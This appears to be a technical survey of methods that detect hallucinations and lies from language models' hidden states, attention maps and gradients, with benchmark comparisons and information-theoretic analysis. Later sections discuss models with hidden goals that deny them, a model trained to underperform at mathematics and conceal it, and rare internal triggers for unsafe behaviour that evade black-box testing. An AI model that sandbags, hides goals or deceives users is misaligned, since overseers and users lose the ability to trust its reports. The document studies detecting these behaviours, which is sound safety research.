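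The method doesn't require known correct answers. Once trained, the probe needs one run of the model instead of ten. It can even estimate the risk before the model begins its answer, using the hidden state at that point.

Like semantic entropy itself, however, the probe learns to treat a question as safe when the model repeats the same error. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, SAPLMA, which is trained on correctness, had a higher AUROC than the semantic entropy probe in nine of twelve combinations. The semantic entropy probe beat the better of the two output-only scores in only five. These tests used the same kind of question for training and testing, but the advantages that *Semantic Entropy Probes* claims for its method over probes trained on correctness are more likely to appear on new tasks.

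Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a logical constraint as its training signal. Researchers write each statement in two versions, one asserting that it is true and the other that it is false, and save the model's hidden state for each. A linear probe turns the two hidden states into probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. If the probe is tracking truth, the two should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. Training therefore minimizes:

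(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

With *p*⁺ = 0.9 and *p*⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the probabilities are consistent but uninformative, and the loss is 0.25.

The formula for contrast-consistent search contains no labels, but it also doesn't specify truth. A probe that rated every true statement as false could satisfy both conditions, so researchers need other information to tell which end of the scale means "true". Any other property that one version of a statement has and the other lacks would also fit. In tests by Beigi and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, contrast-consistent search classified 50% to 58% of answers correctly, depending on the dataset, compared with 58% to 62% for SAPLMA. HaloScope, which Li and colleagues place in the same family, uses the model's unlabelled answers to look for a subspace of the hidden states that distinguishes hallucinations.

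EigenScore needs no training at all, but it does need repeated samples. *INSIDE* (2024) introduced it as a way to measure how much a model's answers differ without clustering their text. The detector saves a hidden state for each of *K* sampled answers and measures how widely these vectors spread. In the version that Aiersilan tested, the formula is:

EigenScore = log det(*XX*ᵀ/*D* + *αI*)

*X* contains the *K* vectors with their average subtracted, *D* is the length of each vector, *I* is the identity matrix, and *α* is a small constant (0.001) that keeps the logarithm finite. The determinant is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how spread out the vectors are in different directions. The original score uses the average of the eigenvalues' logarithms.

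For example, suppose two sampled answers each have a hidden state of two numbers. If the hidden states are identical, both eigenvalues are 0.001 and the score is −13.8. If they are 2 units apart, one eigenvalue rises to about 1 and the score rises to −6.9. A higher score means more variation and a higher estimated risk.

*INSIDE* argues that hidden states retain information about meaning that text and token probabilities lose. EigenScore could therefore detect a difference that clustering misses, or be unaffected by a change in wording that clustering exaggerates. But it still depends on the samples differing, so an error that the model confidently repeats would tend to get a low score. It also takes about as much computation as semantic entropy, because most of the computation is used to generate the samples. *LLM-Check* presents a label-free approach that takes less computation and scores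 a single response from its hidden states, attention maps and output probabilities.

### Attention statistics

Each layer of a model contains several attention heads. For every token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and these weights add up to 1. A head's weights for all the tokens form its attention map, a table with a row and a column for each token. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces about a billion table entries, roughly half of which are zero because heads give no weight to later tokens. Detectors reduce these maps to far fewer numbers.

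Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weights *a*ᵢ:

attention entropy = −Σ *a*ᵢ ln *a*ᵢ

A detector can use the entropy of a model's attention weights, which is higher when attention is spread more evenly across tokens. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94 nats, and four equal weights have 1.39. The premise is that attention concentrates on a few tokens when the text contains clear evidence for the answer. Aiersilan averaged this entropy over the heads of a layer at the last token of the answer. The AUROC was 0.87 to 0.94 on HaluEval-QA, where the prompt includes a relevant passage, and 0.49 to 0.77 on the three datasets without such a passage. Entropy can also rise because a text has more tokens, so differences in length between right and wrong answers may have contributed to the HaluEval result.

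A more direct measure is how much the model attends to the source text compared with its own answer. For a head that is about to produce token *t*, Chuang and colleagues define the lookback ratio as:

lookback ratio = *A*(context) / (*A*(context) + *A*(new))

*A*(context) is the average attention weight on the prompt tokens, and *A*(new) is the average on the tokens the model has written so far. If 100 prompt tokens receive a total weight of 0.6 and 10 new tokens receive 0.4, the averages are 0.006 and 0.04, and the ratio is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.04) = 0.13. Using total weights instead would give a ratio of 0.6. The detector computes a ratio for each of the 1,024 heads, averages each head's ratio over a passage, and passes the results to a logistic regression.

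The training data for the attention detector came from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which summarized 1,000 news articles and answered 2,655 questions about documents. GPT-4o marked the passages that the source did not support. On held-out passages, the detector had an AUROC of 0.91 for question answering and 0.89 for summaries. Classifiers trained on a layer of hidden states reached up to 0.92 and 0.83, respectively. When the detectors scored every run of eight tokens instead of passages with known boundaries, the hidden-state classifiers reached 0.95 to 0.97 on the task they had trained on, compared with 0.85 to 0.87 for the attention detector. On the other task, they scored lower than the attention detector.

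Chuang and colleagues compared the lookback detector with an output-only detector, a text entailment model trained on roughly 731,000 annotated examples. The entailment model scored 0.77 on the summaries. The lookback detector, trained only on question answering, scored 0.85.

Some attention detectors need no labels. RAUQ, which Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, use as their starting point, combines attention with token probabilities. It relies on the observation that, in certain heads, attention to the immediately preceding token tends to drop when the model is making an error. In each layer, the method picks the head that attends most to the preceding token on average. It then calculates the confidence *c*ₜ of every token from the token's probability *p*ₜ, the attention *a*ₜ to the preceding token, and that token's own confidence:

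*c*ₜ = *αp*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*a*ₜ*c*ₜ₋₁

If *α* is 0.5, *p*ₜ is 0.9 and the preceding token's confidence is 0.8, then attention of 0.5 gives a confidence *c*ₜ of 0.65 and attention of 0.1 gives 0.49. The layer's uncertainty is the average of −ln *c*ₜ, and the final score is the highest uncertainty across layers.

Hajji and colleagues replaced attention to the preceding token with average attention to the whole input, and tested the variants on six open-weight models. Semantic entropy detected errors about the world well but generally failed to detect answers that contradict or go beyond the supplied text. Attention to the input worked better on those answers. A model can misread a passage in the same way every time, so its sampled answers can agree and still be wrong. Together with the attention entropy results, these findings suggest that attention is most useful when the model has a source text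 to follow.

### Spectral features of attention maps

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treat each attention map as a network in which tokens pass information to one another. Graph theory offers a standard tool for finding bottlenecks in such a network, the eigenvalues of a matrix called the Laplacian. Here the Laplacian is *D* − *A*, where *A* is the attention map and *D* holds the average attention that each token receives from itself and later tokens. Because tokens can't attend to later ones, half of the matrix is empty, and its eigenvalues are simply the numbers on the diagonal. The detector can read them off without further calculation:

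| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from token 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Attention from token 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Attention from token 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average attention received | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Eigenvalue (average minus attention to itself) | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0 |

LapEigvals keeps the largest eigenvalues from every head, compresses them to 512 numbers and fits a logistic regression to those numbers. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.89 across six datasets. Using all layers worked better than using the best single layer.

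A later paper, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026), offers a simpler account of why this works. The average attention a token receives is an existing measure called the sink score. An attention sink is a token that draws heavy attention from later tokens even though it carries little meaning, such as the marker at the start of a text. Each eigenvalue is a token's sink score minus its attention to itself. The first token can attend only to itself, so this subtraction turns a high sink score into a negative eigenvalue.

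Their detector, SinkProbe, uses the highest sink scores directly. It had the best AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, usually beating the next best method by less than 2%. When the researchers forced the classifier to ignore unhelpful features, it kept only 1% to 4% of all features. They caution that the link between sinks and errors is a correlation, and that running SinkProbe efficiently would require specialized software to avoid storing complete attention maps.

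Both papers compare attention methods only with each other, so they show which statistic works best for someone with access to the weights, but not how much that access improves detection. A trained attention detector may also need adjusting for each model, since models differ in the number and behaviour of their heads. Chuang and colleagues could apply a detector from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the 13-billion-parameter version only after fitting a mapping between the two models' heads, and it did worse than one trained on the larger model. *LEMON* (2026) aims to remove this step by learning from attention maps in a form that carries over to new models.

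### Gradient features

A gradient measures how much a quantity would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. Developers use gradients to adjust the weights during training. A gradient-based detector computes gradients in the same way but uses them as evidence about the answer, without changing the weights.

Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, give the model a question followed by a fixed reply, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately". They calculate the model's average surprise at that reply:

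loss = −(1/|*r*|) Σ ln *p*(*r*ₜ | question, earlier tokens of the reply)

|*r*| is the number of tokens in the reply. The detector differentiates this loss with respect to one set of weights in each layer, the matrices through which the feed-forward component writes its result back into the hidden state. A large entry in the gradient means that a small change in that weight would make the reply noticeably more or less likely.

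These gradients have far too many entries for a small classifier, so the researchers average the gradients of labelled questions within three groups: questions the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or did not answer. For a new question, they measure in each layer how closely the direction of its gradient matches each average. A small transformer makes a prediction from these similarities.

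The gradient depends on the question and the fixed reply, not on the answer the model gives. Like semantic entropy, the method therefore predicts how likely the model is to get a question wrong, and it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

Kamat and colleagues tested eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Range over eleven models |
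|---|---|
| Grad Detect | 0.81–0.86 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.74–0.81 |
| Highest token probability | 0.73–0.79 |
| Probe on last-layer hidden states | 0.69–0.77 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.61–0.68 |

Grad Detect scored 0.05 to 0.07 higher than semantic entropy on each model. The hidden-state probe scored below plain token probability on all eleven models, unlike in Suresh and colleagues' results for most of their models. The probe read only the last layer, so a better one was probably available, and the advantage of gradients over hidden states may be smaller than the table suggests.

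Computing a gradient requires a backward pass, in which the software works from the loss back through the layers. This takes more memory because the software has to keep intermediate results that ordinary text generation can discard. Kamat and colleagues report that the backward pass roughly doubles inference time, or adds 50% if the detector uses only the last five layers. In the same comparison, semantic entropy took ten times as long as generating a single answer. Using only the last five layers reduces accuracy only slightly, but the first five alone also retained 96% to 97% of the full accuracy, so the evidence is not concentrated at the end of the network.

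A label-free version uses only the size of the gradient. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) starts from a standard approximation for how uncertainty about the weights affects a prediction:

variance ≈ *g*ᵀΣ*g*

*g* is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights, and Σ describes how uncertain the weights are. Estimating Σ for billions of weights is impractical, so the method assumes that every weight is equally and independently uncertain. The formula then reduces to a constant times the squared length of the gradient.

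The results were much weaker than Grad Detect's. On TriviaQA, the gradient score performed close to chance. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are ones people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, combining the score with a measure of uncertainty in the data gave an AUROC of 0.63. The paper suggests that gradients help more when a model is uncertain between plausible answers than when a question tests memorized facts. Grad Detect's results on TriviaQA don't fit that explanation well, though Grad Detect differs in using the direction of the gradient and training on labels.

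*CrossHallu* (2026), which examined English and Arabic questions, found that the largest gradient value generally separated hallucinations from other answers better than the smallest did, but the pattern varied between models and datasets. There is less evidence for gradient methods than for probes. Few other independent comparisons exist, and the main reported gains come from papers that propose the methods. Li and colleagues sort white-box detectors into four groups, none of which is specific to gradients.

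### Separating the value of access from the value of labels

The methods differ in what they need for training as well as in what they read:

| Detector | What it reads | What it trains on | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SAPLMA, CLAP | Hidden states | Right and wrong answers | Very little |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | Entropy of sampled answers | Very little |
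| Contrast-consistent search | Hidden states | Paired true and false versions | Two short runs |
| EigenScore | Hidden states | Nothing | Several generations |
| Attention entropy, RAUQ | Attention weights; RAUQ also uses token probabilities | Nothing | Saving attention weights |
| Lookback Lens, LapEigvals, SinkProbe | Attention weights | Right and wrong answers | Saving attention weights |
| Grad Detect | Gradients | Right and wrong answers | One backward pass |
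| Gradient norm | Gradients | Nothing | One backward pass |

Labels can matter more than the choice of signal. In the 2025 study by Binkowski and colleagues, one baseline used each token's attention to itself. A label-free version added up these values by a fixed formula and had an AUROC of 0.53 on TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B. A logistic regression trained with labels on the same values, kept separate for each head, reached 0.84. Both versions had full access to the weights, so the difference came from labels and from learning which heads to use.

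CLAP, the ICR probe and Grad Detect train on labels, but the entropy and perplexity scores they outperform do not, so some of their gains over these output-only detectors may come from the labels. Output-only detectors can use labels too. For example, Pawar and colleagues train classifiers on token probabilities and semantic entropy.

Chuang and colleagues also trained a text-only classifier on the same labels as their attention detector. When both were trained on question answering and tested on summaries, the text classifier's AUROC was 0.55 and the attention detector's was 0.85. When the tasks were swapped, the text classifier scored 0.71 and the attention detector 0.82. These results support a benefit from attention only over a small text model. GPT-4o produced the labels by reading the text, so a judge as capable as GPT-4o would probably have agreed with them far more often than the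 small classifier did.

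## What theory says internal access can add

The white-box gains reported so far combine the effect of internal access with the effects of labels, training and weak black-box baselines. Information theory can help separate these effects because it specifies when a model's internals could give a detector information that the output could not. This depends on the detector's computing power and how much of the situation the output reveals.

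### Why more access should never hurt, and why it sometimes does

A detector that reads a reply together with the hidden states behind it becomes an output-only detector if it gives the hidden states zero weight. Detectors with internal access therefore include every output-only detector, so the best of them can't be worse than the best output-only one.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a formal version of this argument. For a family *V* of detectors, they define the uncertainty about a label *Y*, such as "lie", as the lowest average loss that any member can reach after reading *X*:

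*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log *f*[*X*](*Y*)

Here *f*[*X*](*Y*) is the probability that detector *f* assigns to the true label. Xu and colleagues require every family to include detectors that ignore *X*, a condition they call "optional ignorance". Reading *X* therefore never raises the minimum.

The argument applies only to detectors that read the text as well as the internals. Many probes read only a single hidden state, so a judge with the whole transcript can beat them.

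It also concerns the best detector in the family, which researchers have to look for with limited data. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating these quantities from *N* examples. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The bound is also larger for more flexible families, and adding thousands of hidden-state numbers to a detector's input makes the family more flexible and overfitting more likely.

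Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They trained networks to predict words' parts of speech in eleven languages. Some networks read hidden states from BERT, an early language model, and others read fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. A BERT hidden state almost certainly identifies its word, so an ideal probe could do at least as well with BERT as with fastText. Yet the estimated gain from BERT was negative in six languages, including Turkish, where it was −0.13 bits out of a total uncertainty of about 3 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to the finite training sets.

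A detector that is optimal on its training distribution is not guaranteed to perform well on a different one. It may rely on a feature that predicts lies in one dataset but is unrelated to lying in another, or predicts truthful answers instead. *PARALLAX* (2026) warns that this reversal can happen when a probe trained on supplied text scores answers the model generates itself.

### Hidden states are a function of the text

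A fixed model's hidden states depend only on the tokens in its context. The model may choose each token at random, but the chosen token then appears in the text, so running the model on the same text again gives the same hidden states, apart from small numerical differences. A detector with the weights, the full text and unlimited computing power could therefore calculate the hidden states itself, and being given them would add no information.

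The general rule is the data-processing inequality. If *h*(*X*) is any function of the text *X*, then:

*I*(*Y*; *h*(*X*)) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

*I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the two sides are equal if different texts always produce different hidden states, because a detector with unlimited computing power could then recover the text from the hidden states.

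Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts produce different hidden states in standard language models with probability one, even when only the last token's hidden state is considered. They also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that shared a hidden state. The proof doesn't cover quantized models, which store numbers at reduced precision. Rounding could make two hidden states identical, but that would only remove information.

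In this strict sense, the hidden states of a known model contain as much information about its errors as the text does. If a probe beats a text-only detector that was given the whole context, the text-only detector failed to use information in that context.

### Usable information

An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but only someone who can decrypt it can use it. Xu and colleagues use this example to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure for detectors with limited computing power. They define usable information as the reduction in uncertainty that a particular family of detectors can achieve:

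*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

*H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y* without *X*. Decryption increases usable information without adding mutual information, so the data-processing inequality doesn't apply to usable information.

A language model's layers can do work that a detector would otherwise have to do itself. For example, a small text classifier that has never learned geography can't tell that "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false. A large model may combine the words with stored knowledge as it processes them, and a linear probe might then need only a weighted sum of the hidden states to detect the error. A judge model with the same knowledge can detect the error from the text alone, so the value of the hidden states depends on how capable the black-box detector is.

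To measure this value, researchers need to know what the hidden states add to the output. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose training one detector on a baseline *B* and another on *B* together with the hidden states *h*. The difference estimates:

*I*ᵥ(*h* → *Y* | *B*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*, *h*)

Suppose a detector classifies 85% of replies correctly from the text, 70% from hidden states and 92% from both. Adding hidden states to the text improves accuracy by 7 points, even though hidden states alone are 15 points less accurate than text alone.

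How well a probe detects errors on its own is a poor guide to how much internal access adds to a baseline. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tests hidden states alone and in combination with a baseline on two tasks. In one, the label depends on whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base. The other uses multiple-choice questions. Hidden states alone detected errors better on the identifier task than on the multiple-choice questions, but they raised the baseline's AUROC less, by only 0.0016 for a Qwen model and 0.0040 for a Llama model, compared with 0.0289 and 0.0596 on the multiple-choice questions. The baseline was already close to perfect on the identifier task, since knowing which identifier was involved gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen.

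The result also depends on what the baseline includes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, and its baseline includes question difficulty. Compared with that baseline, hidden states from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions across different questions. They could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, where difficulty doesn't help because it is the same for both answers.

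Hidden states can also reduce the number of labelled examples a detector needs, a benefit that usable information doesn't measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This number reflects both how well a probe predicts the labels and how much effort it takes to reach that quality. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, detectors with one layer of hidden states needed far fewer labelled transcripts to match detectors without hidden states.

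The amount of computation also matters when judging a model's reports about itself. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a report as introspection only if it is more reliable than any a third party could produce with the same computation or less. They asked four commercial models whether their sampling temperature, the setting for randomness, was high or low. The models were no more accurate about themselves than other models that read the same prompt and output sentence. By the same standard, a probe that matches a judge while using much less computation has an advantage, even if it detects nothing that the judge would miss.

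Output-only detectors can also use the model's own computation by asking it further questions. Ten sampled answers, for example, come from the same weights that produced the hidden states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that a model can predict its own behaviour by simulating its response, and that an outside observer can't work out that response from the prompt. The best output-only alternative to a probe may therefore be a detector that questions the model.

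### When the text leaves out something that matters

Internals can supply new information when the label depends on a fact that the detector can't see. Let *z* be that fact, such as which model wrote the reply or what its system prompt said. A text-only detector can at best average over the possibilities:

P(lie | text) = Σ P(*z* | text) · P(lie | text, *z*)

The hidden states also depend on *z*, because a different model or prompt produces different numbers. They may therefore help identify *z* when the text can't.

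Suppose an auditor receives the reply "I have no hidden goal" from one of two models, each equally likely. Model A has a hidden goal and model B has none.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | "I have no hidden goal" | "I have no hidden goal" |
| Correct label | Lie | Honest |
| Best text-only estimate of P(lie) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Typical estimate from a good probe | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The text-only detector has an AUROC of 0.5 and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. If the probe gives its predicted label a probability of 0.9 and is correct 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The hidden states therefore provide 0.53 bits of information that no analysis of the reply could.

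*SIFT* (2026), which tests whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, proves that a detector must give two mechanisms the same score if they respond identically to every test it can run. A larger detector or more data from the same tests won't help tell them apart.

The condition is strict, because two models can give the same reply to one question and still differ on others. An auditor who asks about other subjects may notice that model A keeps steering users towards one product. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) distinguish contextual falsehoods, which contradict something in the transcript, from introspective ones, which can't be detected without knowledge about the model. They built a pair like A and B, and their probe could tell the identical denials apart. But on hidden goals more generally, comparing the model's own probabilities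 for "yes" and "no" worked about as well as the probe.

Rare triggers make black-box testing much less effective. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses a model that behaves safely unless an internal variable switches on. If the variable switches on for a share *ε* of random test queries, the chance that *m* queries all miss it is (1 − *ε*)ᵐ. With *ε* at one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the unsafe behaviour at least once.

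Srivastava finds that with internal access, the number of samples needed depends on how accurately a probe reads the variable. But the white-box tester can also draw samples from real use, which the output-only tester can't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of internals. On a query that leaves the variable off, a probe might correctly read it as off and reveal nothing about the danger. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that internal states can distinguish two models that behave alike only if their internal computations differ systematically.

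Hidden instructions are a more favourable case for white-box detectors. If an operator's system prompt tells the model to deceive users, a judge that sees only the conversation may have no evidence of this. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the model's last hidden state almost certainly identifies the entire prompt. Given one layer's hidden states for all tokens, their algorithm recovers the exact text by trying vocabulary items at each position until one matches. But a simple probe may still fail to extract the relevant instruction.

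The complete set of next-token probabilities also almost surely identifies the prompt, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). If the interface returned all of these probabilities, a grey-box detector could in principle recover the instruction from them. Showing the judge the system prompt and the written reasoning would be simpler. For a known model, hidden states would then provide no extra information, and their only advantage would be that the detector needs less computation and fewer examples.

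### Errors with no internal sign

A probe can't detect an error that the model processes just like a correct answer. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a model's strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago may lead it to say correctly that he studied there, and also that he was born there, which is false.

To find such errors, Cheang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 factual statements. They then blocked attention from the subject's name to the last token and measured how much the predicted next token changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, they classed it as "associated". The other errors were "unassociated". They trained and tested detectors separately on each kind:

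| Detector | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The best probe improved on token probability by 0.20 for associated errors, where detection remained poor, and by 0.07 for unassociated ones. The probes had labelled training data as well as internal access, and the study didn't test a judge or stated confidence. Associated errors are defined as those that depend on the subject in a similar way to correct answers, which accounts for part of the overlap between the two groups. However, the groups also looked alike in measurements not used for the labelling.

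*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) explains why a model might lack an internal signal for correctness. Whether an answer is correct depends on both the output and the world, and the model does not necessarily represent how the two relate. The model itself determines whether it refuses, however, so its internals must encode refusal. In the paper's tests, a probe on hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than the strongest baseline built from prompt features, a difference within the noise.

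"No internal sign" is harder to define precisely. *D-Score* (2026) defines an unsupported claim as leaving a trace if an ideal probe with access to everything inside the model would give the claim a low probability of being true. With unlimited computing power and outside knowledge, such a probe could reconstruct the text and check the facts itself, so every false claim would leave a trace. The definition is more useful when restricted to a limited family of probes. An error then has no usable internal sign if hidden states don't help those probes detect it beyond what the output already shows.

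A similar limit applies to lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a model trained to underperform at mathematics and deny it, and their probe separated its false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.63. When the context included an example of the behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They suggest that the model may not have believed it had the goal of underperforming until it saw the example, in which case its earlier denials were false but not lies.

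### Predictions for the experiments

| Situation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The visible text settles the label | Hidden states help a weak text detector, but the gain shrinks as judges improve or labelled examples increase |
| The label depends on an unseen model or instruction | Text-only detectors stay at chance on identical replies, while probes can do better |
| The error leaves no usable internal sign | Probes add nothing, and detection requires outside evidence such as a fact-check |
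| The test material differs from the training data | Hidden states may help or harm |

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) divides a hidden state into a public part, which reflects features of the question that any model could represent, and a private part, such as whether this particular model recalled the fact. Any gain from a probe could come from either part. Another model's hidden states for the same question should work just as well if the probe relies on the public part, but less well if it relies on the private part, especially on questions that only one of the two models gets right.

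## Head-to-head benchmarks on factual, reasoning and agent tasks

Testing these predictions requires studies in which many detectors score the same answers. The broadest is the OpenHalDet benchmark, which Li and colleagues released in June 2026. It runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets covering question answering, summarization, mathematics, science, code, tool calls and multilingual questions. Four Llama and Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters write the answers, and Llama-3.3-70B also answers seven of the datasets.

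For each question, the model writes one main answer that every detector scores, and five more for the detectors that check consistency. The software stores the text, token probabilities and hidden states, and gives each detector only what its access level allows. Differences between the detectors' results therefore can't come from different prompts, answers or labels, as they can when each paper tests its method with its own setup.

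This design can rank detectors but can't show why one wins. A probe might beat perplexity because hidden states hold more usable information, because the probe was trained on labelled answers, or because it learned which questions are hard. The benchmark also doesn't include a separate judge model that reads the answer, so the best output-only detector may be missing.

The source of the answers can change the result even more than the choice of detector. Aiersilan's probes scored right and wrong answers that the datasets supplied, while Li and colleagues use answers the model wrote itself. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA and HaluEval-QA:

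| Dataset and source of answers | Best probe | Best sampling-based detector | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, supplied | 0.914 | 0.511 | 0.403 |
| TruthfulQA, own | 0.773 | 0.666 | 0.107 |
| HaluEval-QA, supplied | 0.998 | 0.529 | 0.469 |
| HaluEval-QA, own | 0.872 | 0.817 | 0.055 |

Most of the gap disappears when the model writes the answers. The two studies also differ in their sampling methods, numerical precision and number of examples, so the source of the answers may not account for all of the change. Supplied answers may also let a detector score well by recognizing the style of each source. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports AUROCs of up to 0.986 for a detector that reads hidden states, but in its version of TriviaQA the right answers come from the dataset and the wrong ones from a small model, Gemma-2-2B.

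### Where white-box detectors lead

The table below lists the best detector at each access level for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows the best white-box detector's lead over the best output-only detector, as a range across the four main models.

| Task | Best with text only | Best with probabilities | Best white-box | White-box lead, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | SelfCheckGPT-NLI, 0.74 | Perplexity, 0.76 | PRISM, 0.82 | +0.04 to +0.07 |
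| Answers from retrieved documents | SelfCheckGPT-NLI, 0.71 | Self-evaluation, 0.73 | PRISM, 0.80 | +0.07 to +0.09 |
| Summarization | SelfCheckGPT-NLI, 0.64 | Perplexity, 0.64 | PRISM, 0.68 | −0.08 to +0.07 |
| Mathematics | SelfCheckGPT-NLI, 0.81 | Self-evaluation, 0.80 | MIND, 0.84 | −0.02 to +0.03 |
| Science theorems | SelfCheckGPT-BERTScore, 0.74 | SAR, 0.74 | PRISM, 0.81 | +0.05 to +0.10 |
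| Code | SelfCheckGPT-BERTScore, 0.67 | Sample likelihood, 0.71 | EigenScore, 0.72 | −0.01 to +0.02 |
| Agent tool calls | SelfCheckGPT-BERTScore, 0.79 | Perplexity, 0.83 | SAPLMA, 0.93 | +0.08 to +0.18 |
| Multilingual questions | SelfCheckGPT-BERTScore, 0.74 | SAR, 0.72 | MIND, 0.73 | −0.05 to +0.07 |

SelfCheckGPT-NLI is the variant that uses a natural language inference model, and SelfCheckGPT-BERTScore measures how similar the answer is to the samples. Self-evaluation is a version of P(True). "Sample likelihood" is the benchmark's LN-Entropy score, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own samples. SAR also weights the samples by how close they are in meaning. MIND is a probe that combines the last token's hidden state with the average hidden state over the answer, and PRISM is a probe that adds a prompt meant to make the hidden states more informative about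 truth.

White-box detectors led on all four models in question answering, retrieved documents, science and tool calls. On the other four tasks, the winner depended on the model. Overall, white-box detectors led in 25 of the 32 combinations of task and model.

The winners in the table are known only from the results, so someone deploying a detector couldn't pick them in advance. When a single detector is used on all 17 datasets, the best white-box detector beats the best output-only one by 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the model. The best white-box detector is SAPLMA or MIND on every model. The best output-only detector is perplexity on one model, SelfCheckGPT-BERTScore on another, and self-evaluation on the two Qwen models.

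White-box detectors have their largest lead on tool calls, where the model receives a request and a list of tools and must write the exact call in a structured format. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA scored 0.932 and perplexity 0.832. On Llama-3.2-3B, MIND scored 0.88 and no output-only detector exceeded 0.71. Consistency checks may do worse here because the entailment model behind SelfCheckGPT-NLI was trained on ordinary sentences, not code-like tool calls, but the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

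### Where the lead shrinks or reverses

In summarization, white-box detectors led on three of the four models. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B, where the black-box SelfCheckGPT-NLI reached 0.70 and the best white-box detector 0.62. The test set has only 200 summaries, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.63 to 0.77 and 0.55 to 0.70). Summarization was hard for every method, with no detector exceeding 0.70 on any model.

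EigenScore was the best white-box detector on code for both Llama models. It compares several samples, so its narrow results against output-only methods are weak evidence of what a single answer's hidden states add. The code results are also noisy because one of the two datasets, HumanEval, has only 33 test problems. On these problems, with Llama-3.2-3B, self-evaluation scored 0.87 (interval 0.73 to 0.97) and SAPLMA scored 0.78 (interval 0.56 to 0.94).

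Multilingual results vary by model. On Llama-3.2-3B, SAR led the best white-box detector by 0.05, but on Qwen3-8B the best white-box detector led by 0.07. In mathematics, output-only methods were slightly ahead on both Qwen models. For Qwen3-14B, self-evaluation reached an AUROC of 0.999 on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, so access to the model's internals could add little on such problems.

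The white-box lead also depends on the type of question. On TriviaQA, the best white-box detector ranged from 0.003 behind the best output-only one to 0.06 ahead. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the best white-box detector led by 0.06 to 0.19. This is consistent with sampling methods being weak at detecting errors that a model repeats. However, TruthfulQA has only 154 test questions, and a trained probe could also learn which kinds of question attract misconceptions.

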